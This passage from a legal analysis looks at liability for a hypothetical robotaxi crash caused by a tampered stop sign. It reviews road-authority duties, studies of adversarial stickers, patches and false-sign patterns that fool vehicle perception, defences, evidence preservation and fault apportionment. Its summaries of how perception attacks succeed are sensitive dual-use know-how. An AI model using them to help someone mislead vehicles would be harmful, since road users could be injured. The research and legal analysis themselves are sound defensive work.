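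English law is even less helpful to victims. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), a driver who hit a bus near the crest of a hill argued that the council should have repainted the word "SLOW" on the road. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the council's statutory duty to maintain the road did not include providing such markings. If the invented crash happened in England, the robotaxi's insurer would pay the cyclist but might well recover nothing from the road authority.

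### Two days' notice in the invented crash

If the invented crash happened in Texas, the report would be the cyclist's best evidence against the authority. The report would have to reach the body responsible for the sign and identify the junction clearly enough for a crew to find it. An authority might argue that a vague message about graffiti did not give it notice that a stop sign was unusable. A clear report should satisfy the notice requirement under either Texas provision, so the cyclist would not have to settle whether the teenager had destroyed the sign or only changed its condition.

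The remaining question is whether two days was a reasonable time. *Bradley Dragoo v. City of Fort Worth, Texas* (2021) offers a rough comparison. After Dragoo sued over a missing sign, the city received a report that somebody had knocked the sign down, and the city replaced it two days later. This suggests that two days is realistic for a city crew, although no court decided that it was quick enough. The dispute was about notice and causation, including the city's argument that Dragoo had crashed before reaching the place where the sign would have stood.

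Two days seems too long for the authority to do nothing about a junction without a working stop sign. Even if a replacement takes time to make, a crew can put up a temporary sign within hours. The authority could also warn robotaxi operators. The cyclist would have a reasonable but uncertain case. A jury would probably want to know when the report arrived, how busy the junction was and what other emergencies the crew had.

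Winning this claim would still not cover the cyclist's $1,000,000 loss, because Texas generally caps what one injured person can recover from the state or a city at $250,000. The teenager's $20,000 would bring the total to $270,000, leaving $730,000 unpaid unless the manufacturer or operator is also liable. Claimants against Texas authorities also normally have to give formal notice of the claim within six months, unless the authority already knows about it. Fort Worth relied on that requirement against Dragoo, and the trial court dismissed his claims.

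### A sticker that deceives only machines

An authority's duty is harder to establish if people can still read the sign. A small sticker does not remove or destroy a stop sign in the ordinary sense, so the cyclist would have to argue that it is a "condition". In *Lorig v. City of Mission* (1982), which the court of appeals discussed in *Gonzalez*, the Texas Supreme Court held that trees or branches hiding a stop sign from drivers were a condition. But drivers can still read a sign with a small sticker on it, so a Texas court would probably conclude that the sign still worked.

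The 2023 edition of the American manual on traffic signs and markings added a part on automated vehicles to help agencies prepare their roads for them. This may gradually change what counts as good maintenance, but it does not oblige crews to remove every harmless-looking sticker. Crews could not know which ones mattered, because neither a driver nor an inspector can tell by looking which pattern will mislead a particular company's software.

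It would be reasonable to expect an authority to act once someone reports that vehicles are misreading a specific sign. Removing a sticker takes minutes and protects cyclists and pedestrians who never chose to rely on the software. Requiring authorities to search for stickers would make much less sense, because operators are better placed to find them. If an operator reported a sticker but kept sending vehicles through the junction, the cyclist would have a stronger claim against the operator.

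### Public money and private fleets

Even a duty limited to reported stickers would cost money, and critics can object that taxpayers would be subsidising private companies. If a city removes stickers only because a robotaxi cannot handle them, it is paying for a weakness in the manufacturer's product and may be relieving the manufacturer of the need to fix the software.

The objection does not apply to ordinary sign repair. A bent or painted-over stop sign endangers everyone, and cities had to repair such signs long before robotaxis existed. A city could charge robotaxi companies for removing stickers that mislead only machines. If it removed 2,000 a year at $150 each, the work would cost $300,000 a year, or $60 for each vehicle in a fleet of 5,000. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a modest fee could cover the work. Texas cities could not charge such a fee, because the state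 prohibits them from regulating automated vehicles.

Robotaxi companies could also report damaged signs sooner than residents do, because their cars pass the same signs many times a day. Faster reports would help human drivers too. Under the Texas rule, however, each report may count as actual notice. A city that received 1,000 automated reports a month but could deal with only 600 could be sued over the other 400, so its lawyers might advise it not to accept any. A legislature could remove the incentive to refuse reports by giving authorities a fixed time to act on them, with the shortest deadline for stop signs and traffic lights.

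## How easily vehicles are misled and how often people interfere with them

The four views on who should pay depend partly on different beliefs about the facts. If tampering is foreseeable and a reasonable design can withstand it, the cyclist has a strong case against the manufacturer. The case for relying on the tamperer, an insurer or the road authority is stronger if tampering is very rare or no affordable design can withstand it. Researchers have tested vehicles and their software for years, but people who interfere with vehicles on the street have mostly used much cruder methods.

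### The early tests

The trick in the invented crash comes from a 2018 study in which Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used black and white stickers. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, credit them with the first study of how robust sign classifiers are. But Eykholt's team tested research software on photographs and video, and did not test whether a car would stop.

In 2019, researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, placed small stickers on the road that led a Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, to detect a nonexistent lane and steer towards the oncoming one. Tesla replied that a driver could easily take over, but a driverless robotaxi would not have that safeguard.

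*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. The following year, researchers at the security company McAfee put a short piece of tape on a 35 mph sign. Two Teslas from 2016 read the limit as 85 mph and began to accelerate under cruise control. A newer version of the same camera system did not misread the sign, which suggests a safer design was feasible.

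These tests make it hard for a manufacturer to claim that it didn't know about the problem. They are weaker evidence about current vehicles, because each test covered only one or two systems that are now old.

### Tests on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks worked on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

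The researchers reproduced three published methods of making a sign undetectable. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the altered signs using two publicly available models and tested whether the effect carried over to the cars. Most real tamperers would have to do the same. The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, running each one three times on the roof of a car park.

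The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, both making the same car miss a stop sign, and the remaining 28 failed every time. The other car that could recognise stop signs did so in all 18 of its runs with altered signs.

One likely reason for the failures is that some of the cars store signs in memory. In a separate test, the researchers showed each of the four cars a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three cars still had the sign in memory. These cars need to recognise a sign only once, so a tamperer has to hide it the whole time the car is approaching.

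A car that remembers the signs it detects is less likely to miss an altered stop sign but more likely to be fooled by a false one. Suppose the car gets ten looks at a stop sign, and an alteration has a 90% chance of hiding the sign on each look. The chance of hiding it all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the car has only a 10% chance of mistaking a pattern for a sign on each look, the chance of at least one mistake in ten looks is about 65%. These figures are only a guide, because successive looks at the same sign are not independent. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even when the attacker knew the target software.

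Memory cannot fully explain these results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the altered stop signs had it. Differences in the recognition software probably mattered at least as much.

The tests also had limits. The researchers drove at only 5 mph for safety, which gave each car about six times as many chances to detect a sign as it would have at 30 mph. Three runs are few, since an attack that worked half the time would fail all three one time in eight. Because these were driver-assistance systems, Wang and colleagues measured what appeared on the dashboard, not whether a car stopped.

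A manufacturer could use the results to argue that a trick from a research paper will usually fail on a real car. But after a crash, the same results may help the cyclist. If a competitor's car recognised the stop sign in every run, a safer design was evidently available, much as engine immobilisers were available to Kia. Four cars are too few to establish an industry standard, but an expert could repeat the test with the sign from the crash.

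### Patterns that vehicles mistake for signs

Besides hiding real signs, people can mislead a vehicle into detecting signs that do not exist. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) describes patterns that look to people like graffiti or advertising but that software recognises as traffic signs. The researchers drove cars from two leading brands past the patterns, ten times in each scenario. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning although there was no such sign.

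They also filmed the patterns outdoors with a camera like those used in self-driving systems and ran the video through recognition software. On average, the software detected the false sign in 83.3% of frames. For a false stop sign, the rate was 85.4% in sunshine but 47.8% at night. In a driving simulator, the vehicle stopped needlessly in all ten trials. Patterns from earlier methods never made it stop, because the software recognised them only at short range, too late to affect the vehicle's driving.

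The patterns were less natural than the description suggests. Of the 121 people Ma and colleagues surveyed, only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life, though only 21% thought they contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign.

The 97% success rate is far higher than the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues found, partly because the two studies measured different things. A false sign has to work only once, and the newer patterns also carried over better to unfamiliar software. Ma and colleagues tested only two commercial systems, so other brands may be harder to mislead.

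A hidden stop sign can send a vehicle into cross traffic, while a false one can make it brake suddenly in front of another car. A detailed map helps less against a false stop sign, because a robotaxi has to obey temporary signs that its map does not show. A manufacturer therefore has a better excuse when its vehicle stops unnecessarily than when it runs a mapped stop sign, although the manufacturer could still be liable if the vehicle braked much harder than it needed to.

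### Several sensors and complete driving systems

Robotaxi companies often use several kinds of sensor, so radar or lidar might correct a camera's mistakes. In October 2026, Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested this on five research systems that combine a camera with radar, altering either the images or the radar data from recorded drives (*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*).

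Interference with the camera did much more damage. In the two systems that detect objects, mild blurring reduced accuracy by 14% and 20%, and the strongest blurring by about 25% in both. Mild blurring more than tripled the average error in the worst affected of the other three systems, which estimate distance. By contrast, deleting 70% of the radar points reduced object detection accuracy by less than 3%.

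Zhou and colleagues explain that these systems rely mainly on the camera and filter out much of the radar data. False radar readings therefore do little harm, but accurate ones cannot make up for a bad image. This weakens any argument that a manufacturer has done enough by fitting several sensors. A cyclist who argues that adding radar would have been a safer design also needs evidence that the software would have used it. The study did not include lidar, and its blurred images are closer to interference with a camera than to an altered sign.

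In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a display on the back of a vehicle to mislead the camera-based software driving the vehicle behind it. On 34 of 39 simulated routes, the software drove to a destination the attacker had chosen while still obeying traffic rules, so a passenger might not have noticed. The researchers also used a small physical model car, but no production vehicle.

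In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch in the scene raised the collision rates of two driving programs from 16.7% to 33.3% on one recorded drive. These rates could come from just a dozen situations, in which case each program would have had two extra collisions. Across all the recorded drives, the patch had a much smaller effect on one of the programs.

Most of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed tested attacks on recorded data or in simulation, and only some tested them physically. A manufacturer can fairly object that a simulated failure does not prove that its own vehicle would fail, but this objection is less persuasive when the manufacturer has the vehicle and could run the test itself.

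### From a misread image to a crash

A vehicle travelling at 30 mph covers about 13 metres a second. If its camera takes ten pictures a second, the vehicle moves about 1.3 metres between pictures, so a single misread picture rarely matters. A misreading becomes dangerous when it lasts until the vehicle no longer has room to stop.

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculated that distance for a stop sign. The researchers worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. For a vehicle with speed *s* in km/h, reaction time *r* in seconds and tyre grip *f*, the stopping distance in metres is:

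*sr* / 3.6 + *s*² / (250*f*)

Stopping distance is the distance the vehicle travels before it brakes plus the distance it travels while braking. At 30 mph, with a one-second reaction time, a comfortable stop takes about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. An altered sign that is harmless on a dry day can therefore be dangerous in the rain.

Vassilev and colleagues counted perception as safe only if a group of five recognition models became confident about the sign before the vehicle reached its stopping distance and stayed confident afterwards. They ran about 2,000 simulated scenarios with bad weather, obstructions, graffiti and adversarial patches. A significant portion met the standard. Fog and low light impaired recognition the most, and obstructed signs impaired it further.

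A vehicle has to deal with fog, glare and overhanging branches whether or not anybody tampers with signs. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes an experiment in which reflected sunlight made software read a 30 km/h limit as 80. A manufacturer that objects to the cost of guarding against criminals would need much of the same protection against the weather anyway.

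In an outdoor test, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, drove towards a stop sign with a printed patch on it. The patch had no effect on ordinary recognition software between 20 and 12 metres away, but it hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in every frame between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames within 4 metres.

A vehicle approaching at 30 mph should have started braking before the patch took effect. Whether it finished stopping would depend on whether its software kept a record of the sign after the camera lost it. Without that record, the software might release the brakes a few metres from the junction. Keeping the record could prevent this failure at little cost.

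A vehicle that runs the stop sign will crash only if another road user is in the way and the vehicle fails to detect them or reacts too late. But many vehicles from a fleet may pass the same altered sign. If 100 robotaxis a day pass the junction in the hypothetical crash, 200 pass it in the two days before the crash. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, each attack either worked every time or failed every time, so a sign that misleads one robotaxi may well mislead others running the same software.

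### Defences and their costs

Wu and colleagues also developed a defence, AdROD, and compared it with others. It runs several slightly different versions of the recognition software, so that a patch designed to fool one is less likely to fool them all. The table gives their results for one strong attack on images of stop signs. The accuracy score, between 0 and 1, is for images without any attack.

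| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy without an attack | Computing, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 0.562 | 1 |
| Compressing the image | 75.1% | 0.537 | 6.7 times |
| Smoothing the image | 52.1% | 0.472 | 1.1 times |
| Finding and removing patches | 72.8% | 0.558 | 5.6 times |
| Checking the image with parts masked | 65.1% | 0.557 | 96.6 times |
| Training on attacked stop signs | 19.0% | 0.539 | 1 |
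| AdROD, running continuously | 19.5% | 0.541 | 13.1 times |

Training the software on attacked stop signs worked best here and added no computing once the vehicle was on the road. But it did little to protect the detection of other objects. When the researchers hid people with rectangular patches, the attacks still succeeded 67.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% when AdROD was used. A manufacturer that trained only on known stop-sign attacks could therefore have a strong defense in the hypothetical crash but a weak one if somebody tampered in a different way.

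AdROD's drawback is that it needs a lot of computing power. On the small computer the researchers used, running it continuously cut the processing speed from 66.9 images a second to 5.4. A second version switches on the full defence only when an object suddenly disappears from view. It needs 3% more computing power than unprotected software in normal driving and about five times as much during an attack, so the vehicle must still carry enough computing power for an attack.

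Neither version protects completely. In an independent vehicle security challenge, patches hid the sign from unprotected software in 72% to 76% of frames, and AdROD reduced this to between 22% and 35%. An attacker who knew much of the defence's design was also able to adapt, raising the attack's success rate on stop-sign images from 19.5% to 25.7%.

Defences against false signs have a more serious problem, because they can also make the software miss real ones. Ma and colleagues tested a defence that reduced the success rate of their attack to 44%, but with it the software detected only 4% of genuine signs. A gentler defence preserved 97% of genuine signs, but 83% of the attacks still succeeded. No court should treat the first as a reasonable alternative design, since a vehicle that misses nearly every sign is far more dangerous than one that a rare pattern can fool. Ma and colleagues think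 a better approach is to make the software rely more on the words on a sign, as people do. The software they tested relied more on shape and colour.

Comparing sensors is another possible defence, but researchers have tested it less than its popularity suggests. Khan and colleagues found that only 16 of the 48 papers proposed defences designed for several sensors, often with no evidence that they would stop the attack in question. The cyclist's best alternative design is therefore probably a simpler one. Several production cars already remember signs, and many robotaxis carry a map that records them.

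### Interference on the street

People who interfere with robotaxis have rarely needed any of this research. In July 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise vehicles in San Francisco as a protest. Each vehicle did not move until somebody removed the cone.

Later incidents involved more force. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to a Waymo. Stumpf lists others that people have burned, smashed or ripped apart, and one that somebody crashed into during a street takeover. These were attacks on the vehicles themselves, and better perception would not have prevented them.

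Police in Denver believe that a man who trapped Waymo vehicles with cones also egged them, about 30 times after the service began in September 2026. They had photographs and video of him and traced his car to a company that leases vehicles to rideshare drivers. But they were unsure what they could charge him with.

Thirty incidents are very few for a fleet of Waymo's size. But if the police are right, a single person caused all of them in roughly three months, or two to three a week. An average for the whole fleet is a poor measure of the risk in a neighbourhood where somebody has a grudge against robotaxis.

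Nearly all the known incidents stopped vehicles instead of misdirecting them. Manufacturers usually want a vehicle to stop as a precaution when it cannot interpret its surroundings, and people who put a cone on the bonnet exploit this. An altered stop sign is more dangerous because the vehicle detects no problem and keeps driving. Egg on a camera could have either effect, but a manufacturer can design a vehicle to detect that its camera is obstructed.

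A stopped vehicle can still endanger people, and the manufacturer and operator can reasonably be expected to plan for that. Evidence that people put cones on robotaxis does much less to show that a manufacturer should have expected someone to design a sticker that only a machine would misread.

### Whether anyone has been hurt

There appears to be no documented case of somebody deliberately misleading an automated vehicle's perception and injuring a person as a result.

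The lack of known cases is only partly reassuring. If tampering caused no injuries in the 270 million miles Waymo's vehicles have driven without a driver, the highest plausible rate by a standard statistical rule is about one injury per 90 million miles, or about two a year at Waymo's current pace. The estimate also assumes that someone would have recognised an injury as the result of tampering, but a sticker can disappear before investigators arrive.

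Courts do not need to wait for the first injury from this kind of tampering. People have already died because somebody took down a stop sign that a human driver would have relied on, including Betty Jean Carley in Utah. A manufacturer should expect its autonomous vehicles to encounter the same kind of vandalism on the same roads.

### What a court could call foreseeable

The case for foreseeability is strongest when somebody removes, bends or paints over an official sign, such as a stop sign, as people did long before robotaxis existed. If the vehicle's map recorded the sign but its software ignored the map, the manufacturer would have little excuse.

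Small stickers that deceive only machines are also foreseeable, at least for vehicles designed after the tests of 2018 to 2020. Whether a given vehicle is vulnerable is uncertain, since most published attacks failed on production cars, so the cyclist would need a test of the robotaxi's own software. If the sticker repeatedly misled that software while competitors' vehicles read the sign correctly, the cyclist's claim would be strong. If every vehicle failed, the manufacturer could argue that no reasonable design would have prevented the crash, although the cyclist could still point to the map.

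In November 2025, Ma and colleagues reported results on two brands of production vehicle that made false signs disguised as graffiti or advertising much harder to dismiss as a threat. A manufacturer releasing software in late 2026 should know about such signs. But defences against them are still poor, so it would be fairer to expect the vehicle to brake gently when it is safe than to recognise every false sign.

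People keep stopping autonomous vehicles with cones or by physically blocking them, so this interference is foreseeable. That supports claims about how a company handles a stopped vehicle and its passengers, but it provides much weaker support for claims about a vehicle that runs a stop sign.

Interference with sensors, by laser or other means, is foreseeable in a general sense because researchers have published many such attacks and American regulators have told manufacturers to consider them. There is less evidence that people use these attacks against vehicles on the road, or that the available defences work. A court should be more reluctant to find a defect in these cases unless the vehicle kept driving after it had clearly lost a sensor. Diverting a robotaxi with a display on the vehicle ahead is even more remote, because researchers have shown it only in simulation and on a model car.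 A manufacturer that reproduced the result on its own vehicles and did nothing would be in a much weaker position.

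## Proving tampering and dividing the loss

Foreseeability helps the cyclist only if someone can prove what happened at this junction. A civil court decides whether each disputed fact is more likely than not to be true. In the hypothetical crash, the parties are likely to dispute whether the sign had already been changed when the robotaxi arrived, whether the vehicle misread it, and whether the misreading caused the injury.

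Who has to prove these things depends on the claim. In Britain, a cyclist claiming from the vehicle's insurer has to prove only that the robotaxi was driving itself and caused the crash. A cyclist suing the manufacturer usually has to explain why the vehicle did not stop. The manufacturer may be the most eager to prove tampering, because in many American states it can reduce what it owes by showing that the teenager was at fault. The manufacturer normally has to prove that fault.

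### Evidence from the road and the vehicle

The altered sign is the easiest evidence to lose. The road authority ought to replace it immediately after a crash, and a crew that throws the old one away destroys the best proof of what the vehicle faced. Rain can lift a sticker, or the tamperer can come back and peel it off. Police officers may not think to photograph a sign they can still read. A photograph is a poor substitute anyway, because how a sticker reflects light may affect whether software misreads the sign. Crews could prevent most of these losses by storing any sign they remove from a junction after a crash.

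The company running the robotaxi holds most of the remaining evidence. Its records may include the camera images from the approach, how the software classified the sign, the map data, and when the vehicle braked. The company also needs to keep the software version that was running that day, since it may install a new one within weeks. An engineer could then run the recorded images through the old version, first unchanged and then with the sign digitally restored. If the software plans a stop only for the restored sign, the alteration very probably caused the misreading.

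Footage from other robotaxis can show when the sign changed. If 100 vehicles a day passed the junction, comparing their images could narrow the time of the tampering to minutes. But a company has little reason to keep two days of uneventful footage unless someone quickly tells it the footage matters.

To connect the misreading to the injury, the cyclist needs to know when the vehicle detected them. A comfortable stop from 30 mph takes about 26 metres on a dry road. If the log shows that the robotaxi detected the cyclist 40 metres away and did not brake, the misread sign does not fully explain the crash. If the cyclist emerged from behind a van 10 metres ahead of the robotaxi, stopping at the sign was probably the only way to avoid the crash.

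### Designing vehicles so that attacks leave traces

*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) argues that developers should design machine-learning systems so that attacks can be investigated later, which they were not doing at the time. It recommends alerts when a system is under attack, suitable logs, and plans for responding during an attack and recovering from it. Its main legal reason is that such records can help investigators identify and eventually prosecute an attacker.

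Records can also show which company's work failed. In one example, a drone manufacturer takes a model built by academics, converts it to different software and runs it on a commercial cloud service. If the drone injures somebody, it is hard to establish which component was responsible. A robotaxi might similarly combine one company's cameras with another's map and a third's driving software.

An alert about possible tampering could help prevent a crash as well as investigate one. If a vehicle detected a conflict between its map and its cameras, it could report the junction to the operator, who might then be able to prevent a crash there. But alerts will miss some of the most successful attacks, because attacks usually succeed when the system fails to recognise them. It is therefore important to keep the original images as well as the software's interpretation of them.

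Keeping images of public streets intrudes on privacy, and Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues ask researchers to consider civil liberties. A company could limit the intrusion by keeping detailed footage only after a collision, a report of tampering or a conflict with the map. It is harder to get companies to record their vehicles' mistakes carefully, because doing so creates evidence against them. The law can weaken that disincentive by making missing evidence at least as damaging as unfavourable evidence.

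### American discovery

Before trial in an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents and data from the other and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Either side can also subpoena records from outsiders, such as a separate operator. The federal rules limit discovery to material that is relevant and proportionate to the case. The cyclist could seek the vehicle's logs, the results of any tests with altered signs, and internal messages about weaknesses the engineers already knew about.

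Discovery can take years and cost more than a modest claim is worth, and companies resist it. In a Florida case that did not involve tampering, a family asked the court to rule against Tesla as a penalty, saying the company had repeatedly refused to hand over records of crash tests on the underside of its cars (Law360, *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*).

A company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and it should expect one after its vehicle hits a cyclist. Under the federal rules, if a company loses electronic data because it failed to take reasonable care, the court can take steps to repair the harm to the other side's case. But the court must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the data before it can tell jurors to assume the data was unfavourable, so routine overwriting is unlikely to bring the most severe penalties.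 The cyclist's lawyer should write to the company within days, asking it to keep the software version and the footage from other vehicles.

Sometimes a company has the data but does not produce it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned a 2019 crash in Florida, the car sent a record of the collision to Tesla's servers within minutes, but Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the record. After a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered evidence of the record from the car's own computer, Tesla located its copy and denied hiding it deliberately. Few injured people could afford to hire an expert to recover such evidence.

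### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

Many European legal systems have nothing as broad as American discovery. Article 9 of the EU's new product liability directive partly fills the gap. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when only the company's engineers can interpret a log.

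Under Article 10, the cyclist still has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. But if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. This is a stronger response than the American one because it applies regardless of why the company withheld the evidence.

A similar presumption applies if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. A robotaxi that drives past a readable stop sign arguably malfunctions just as obviously. The manufacturer would reply that sabotage is not an ordinary circumstance, but reasonably foreseeable use is enough, and such use arguably includes driving past damaged signs.

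American courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from the accident itself, but usually only if the evidence makes other causes unlikely. An altered sign is an obvious alternative cause, so this inference helps the cyclist less than the European presumption might.

The directive also helps claimants when the evidence is too complicated. The court must presume a defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulty in proving it. The recitals mention machine learning as one source of such difficulty. To show that a defect is likely, the cyclist might present a test in which competitors' vehicles read the same sign correctly. Manufacturers can rebut all of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the robotaxi recognised the sign and that something else in the road damaged its brakes.

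The presumption for failing to disclose may not apply to a manufacturer that deleted the footage before any claim was made, because it cannot disclose what it no longer has. The cyclist would then have to rely on the other presumptions or on national rules about destroyed evidence.

### Britain's proposed 39 months

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended keeping basic data for 39 months. Existing UN rules for automated lane keeping on motorways required vehicles to be able to store data for only about six months before overwriting it, whereas people normally have three years to bring an injury claim. The extra three months would give insurers time to find the data, because claims often arrive just before the deadline.

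The basic data would include when and where the vehicle started or stopped driving itself, asked a person to take over, or detected a collision. Storage would be cheap, since a vehicle would generate a simple text file with around 5,000 entries a year. Only half of respondents supported the Commissions' original proposal of three years, and others were divided over whether it was too long or too short. A longer period would help children, because a ten-year-old injured in England can generally sue until the age of 21, more than seven years after the 39 months run out.

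These records would help the cyclist more than the insurer. They could show that the robotaxi was at the junction and driving itself, even if it didn't register the impact. The Commissions thought failing to register an impact was a real risk in low-energy collisions with people outside the vehicle. But the records would not show what the sign looked like or how the software read it, and the insurer needs that information to recover its payment from the manufacturer.

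In December 2025, the Department for Transport described additional UN requirements that would come closer to what the insurer needs. After a collision, vehicles would have to store sensor data and the system's commands for braking, steering and acceleration. The draft guidelines did not specify how long anyone had to keep this data.

The Commissions wanted the law to oblige whoever controls the data to give insurers what they need to decide claims fairly and accurately. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead lets ministers impose such obligations when they authorise vehicles and license operators. In December 2025, the department accepted the recommendation but said only that it would consider making disclosure mandatory. It was still considering the 39-month period and promised proposals in a later consultation. Its call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026 (Wright, Argo and Machin,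 2026, *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation*).

Section 88 of the 2024 Act, *Collection, sharing and protection of information* (2024), covers passenger services separately. It allows a permit to require an operator to share data with public authorities and with businesses such as insurers. The permit provisions take effect from 15 May 2026, according to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026). An insurer's access to footage from an early robotaxi may therefore depend on that service's permit conditions.

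Manufacturers told the Commissions they feared insurers would use data requests to search for product liability claims. In a tampering case, however, the data that explains the crash is often the same data that would show a defect. If the manufacturer can withhold it, the insurer may be left with a loss that the manufacturer should bear. *Autonomous Vehicles Policy*, by the British law firm Keoghs, lists the burden of proof where data is incomplete, absent or withheld as an open question, which a presumption like the European one would settle.

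### How a jury divided fault in Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury may have to assign each party a percentage of responsibility. *Benavides*, which involved no tampering with signs or sensors, shows how this can work when a person and a manufacturer both contribute to a crash. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone. He bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

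The jury returned its verdict on 1 August 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. That left 67% for McGee. Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* puts the compensatory damages against Tesla at $42.6 million. If that is 33% of the loss, the whole loss was about $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla did not owe the other roughly $86 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

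In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs had identified three missing protections: a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups reply that none was standard in 2019.

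The appeal also concerns the size of the $200 million punitive award. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla so heavily when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The award exceeds that limit if it is compared with Tesla's share of the loss (4.7 times) but not if it is compared with the whole loss (about 1.5 times). The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

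Even if the verdict survives, it would have limited value as a guide to the robotaxi case, because McGee was supposed to be watching the road and a robotaxi has no such person to take 67% of the blame. The teenager created the danger but was not responsible for supervising the vehicle. A manufacturer can argue that deliberate wrongdoing deserves the largest share, but a jury may not agree. In *Hutcherson v. City of Phoenix* (1998), a jury assigned 75% of the fault for a murder to the city, whose emergency operator had mishandled the victim's call, and 25% to the killer. Arizona's Supreme Court upheld the division.

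### Several-only and joint and several liability

Suppose a jury finds the teenager 70% responsible for the cyclist's $1,000,000 loss, the manufacturer 25% and the road authority 5%. How much the cyclist receives depends on who bears any part of the $700,000 share that the teenager cannot pay.

Under several-only liability, each party owes only its own share. The manufacturer pays $250,000 and the authority pays $50,000. The teenager owes $700,000 but has only $20,000, so the cyclist collects $320,000. If the police never identify the teenager, the cyclist may collect only $300,000, because some states let juries assign fault to an unknown person. Texas, for example, has a procedure for defendants who blame an unidentified criminal.

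Under joint and several liability, the cyclist can collect the whole $1,000,000 from any responsible party. That party can then seek contributions from the others. The manufacturer and the authority, not the cyclist, bear the teenager's unpaid $680,000. If they divide it in proportion to their own shares, 25 to 5, the manufacturer pays about $566,667 of it and the authority about $113,333, bringing their totals to about $816,667 and $163,333.

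The manufacturer would object that it was 25% at fault but paid 82% of the loss, and that objection has some force, particularly when a defendant's share of fault is very small. But the percentages compare how blameworthy the parties were, so they do not mean that the manufacturer caused only a quarter of the injury. If a reasonable design would have stopped the vehicle, the cyclist would have avoided the entire loss, and the cyclist is the only one of the four who did nothing wrong.

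The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability (2000) sets out five alternative systems for dividing liability because it found no majority rule among American states. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only severally liable for pain and similar harm. If $600,000 of the cyclist's loss were economic, the cyclist could collect about $740,000, assuming the teenager's $20,000 went towards the non-economic loss.

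Texas generally imposes joint and several liability only on a defendant that is more than 50% responsible. With the shares above, the cyclist would again receive $320,000. If the manufacturer were 50% responsible, the teenager 45% and the authority 5%, the cyclist would collect $570,000. Moving one percentage point from the teenager to the manufacturer would make the manufacturer liable for the whole $1,000,000.

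### When the tamperer meant to hurt somebody

Several-only liability works oddly when a defendant's fault is failing to guard against someone else's deliberate wrong. The worse the wrongdoer behaves, the larger the share of fault a jury is likely to assign to them, and the less the careless defendant pays. A landlord who left a front-door lock broken could owe an injured tenant very little because the attacker was so much more to blame.

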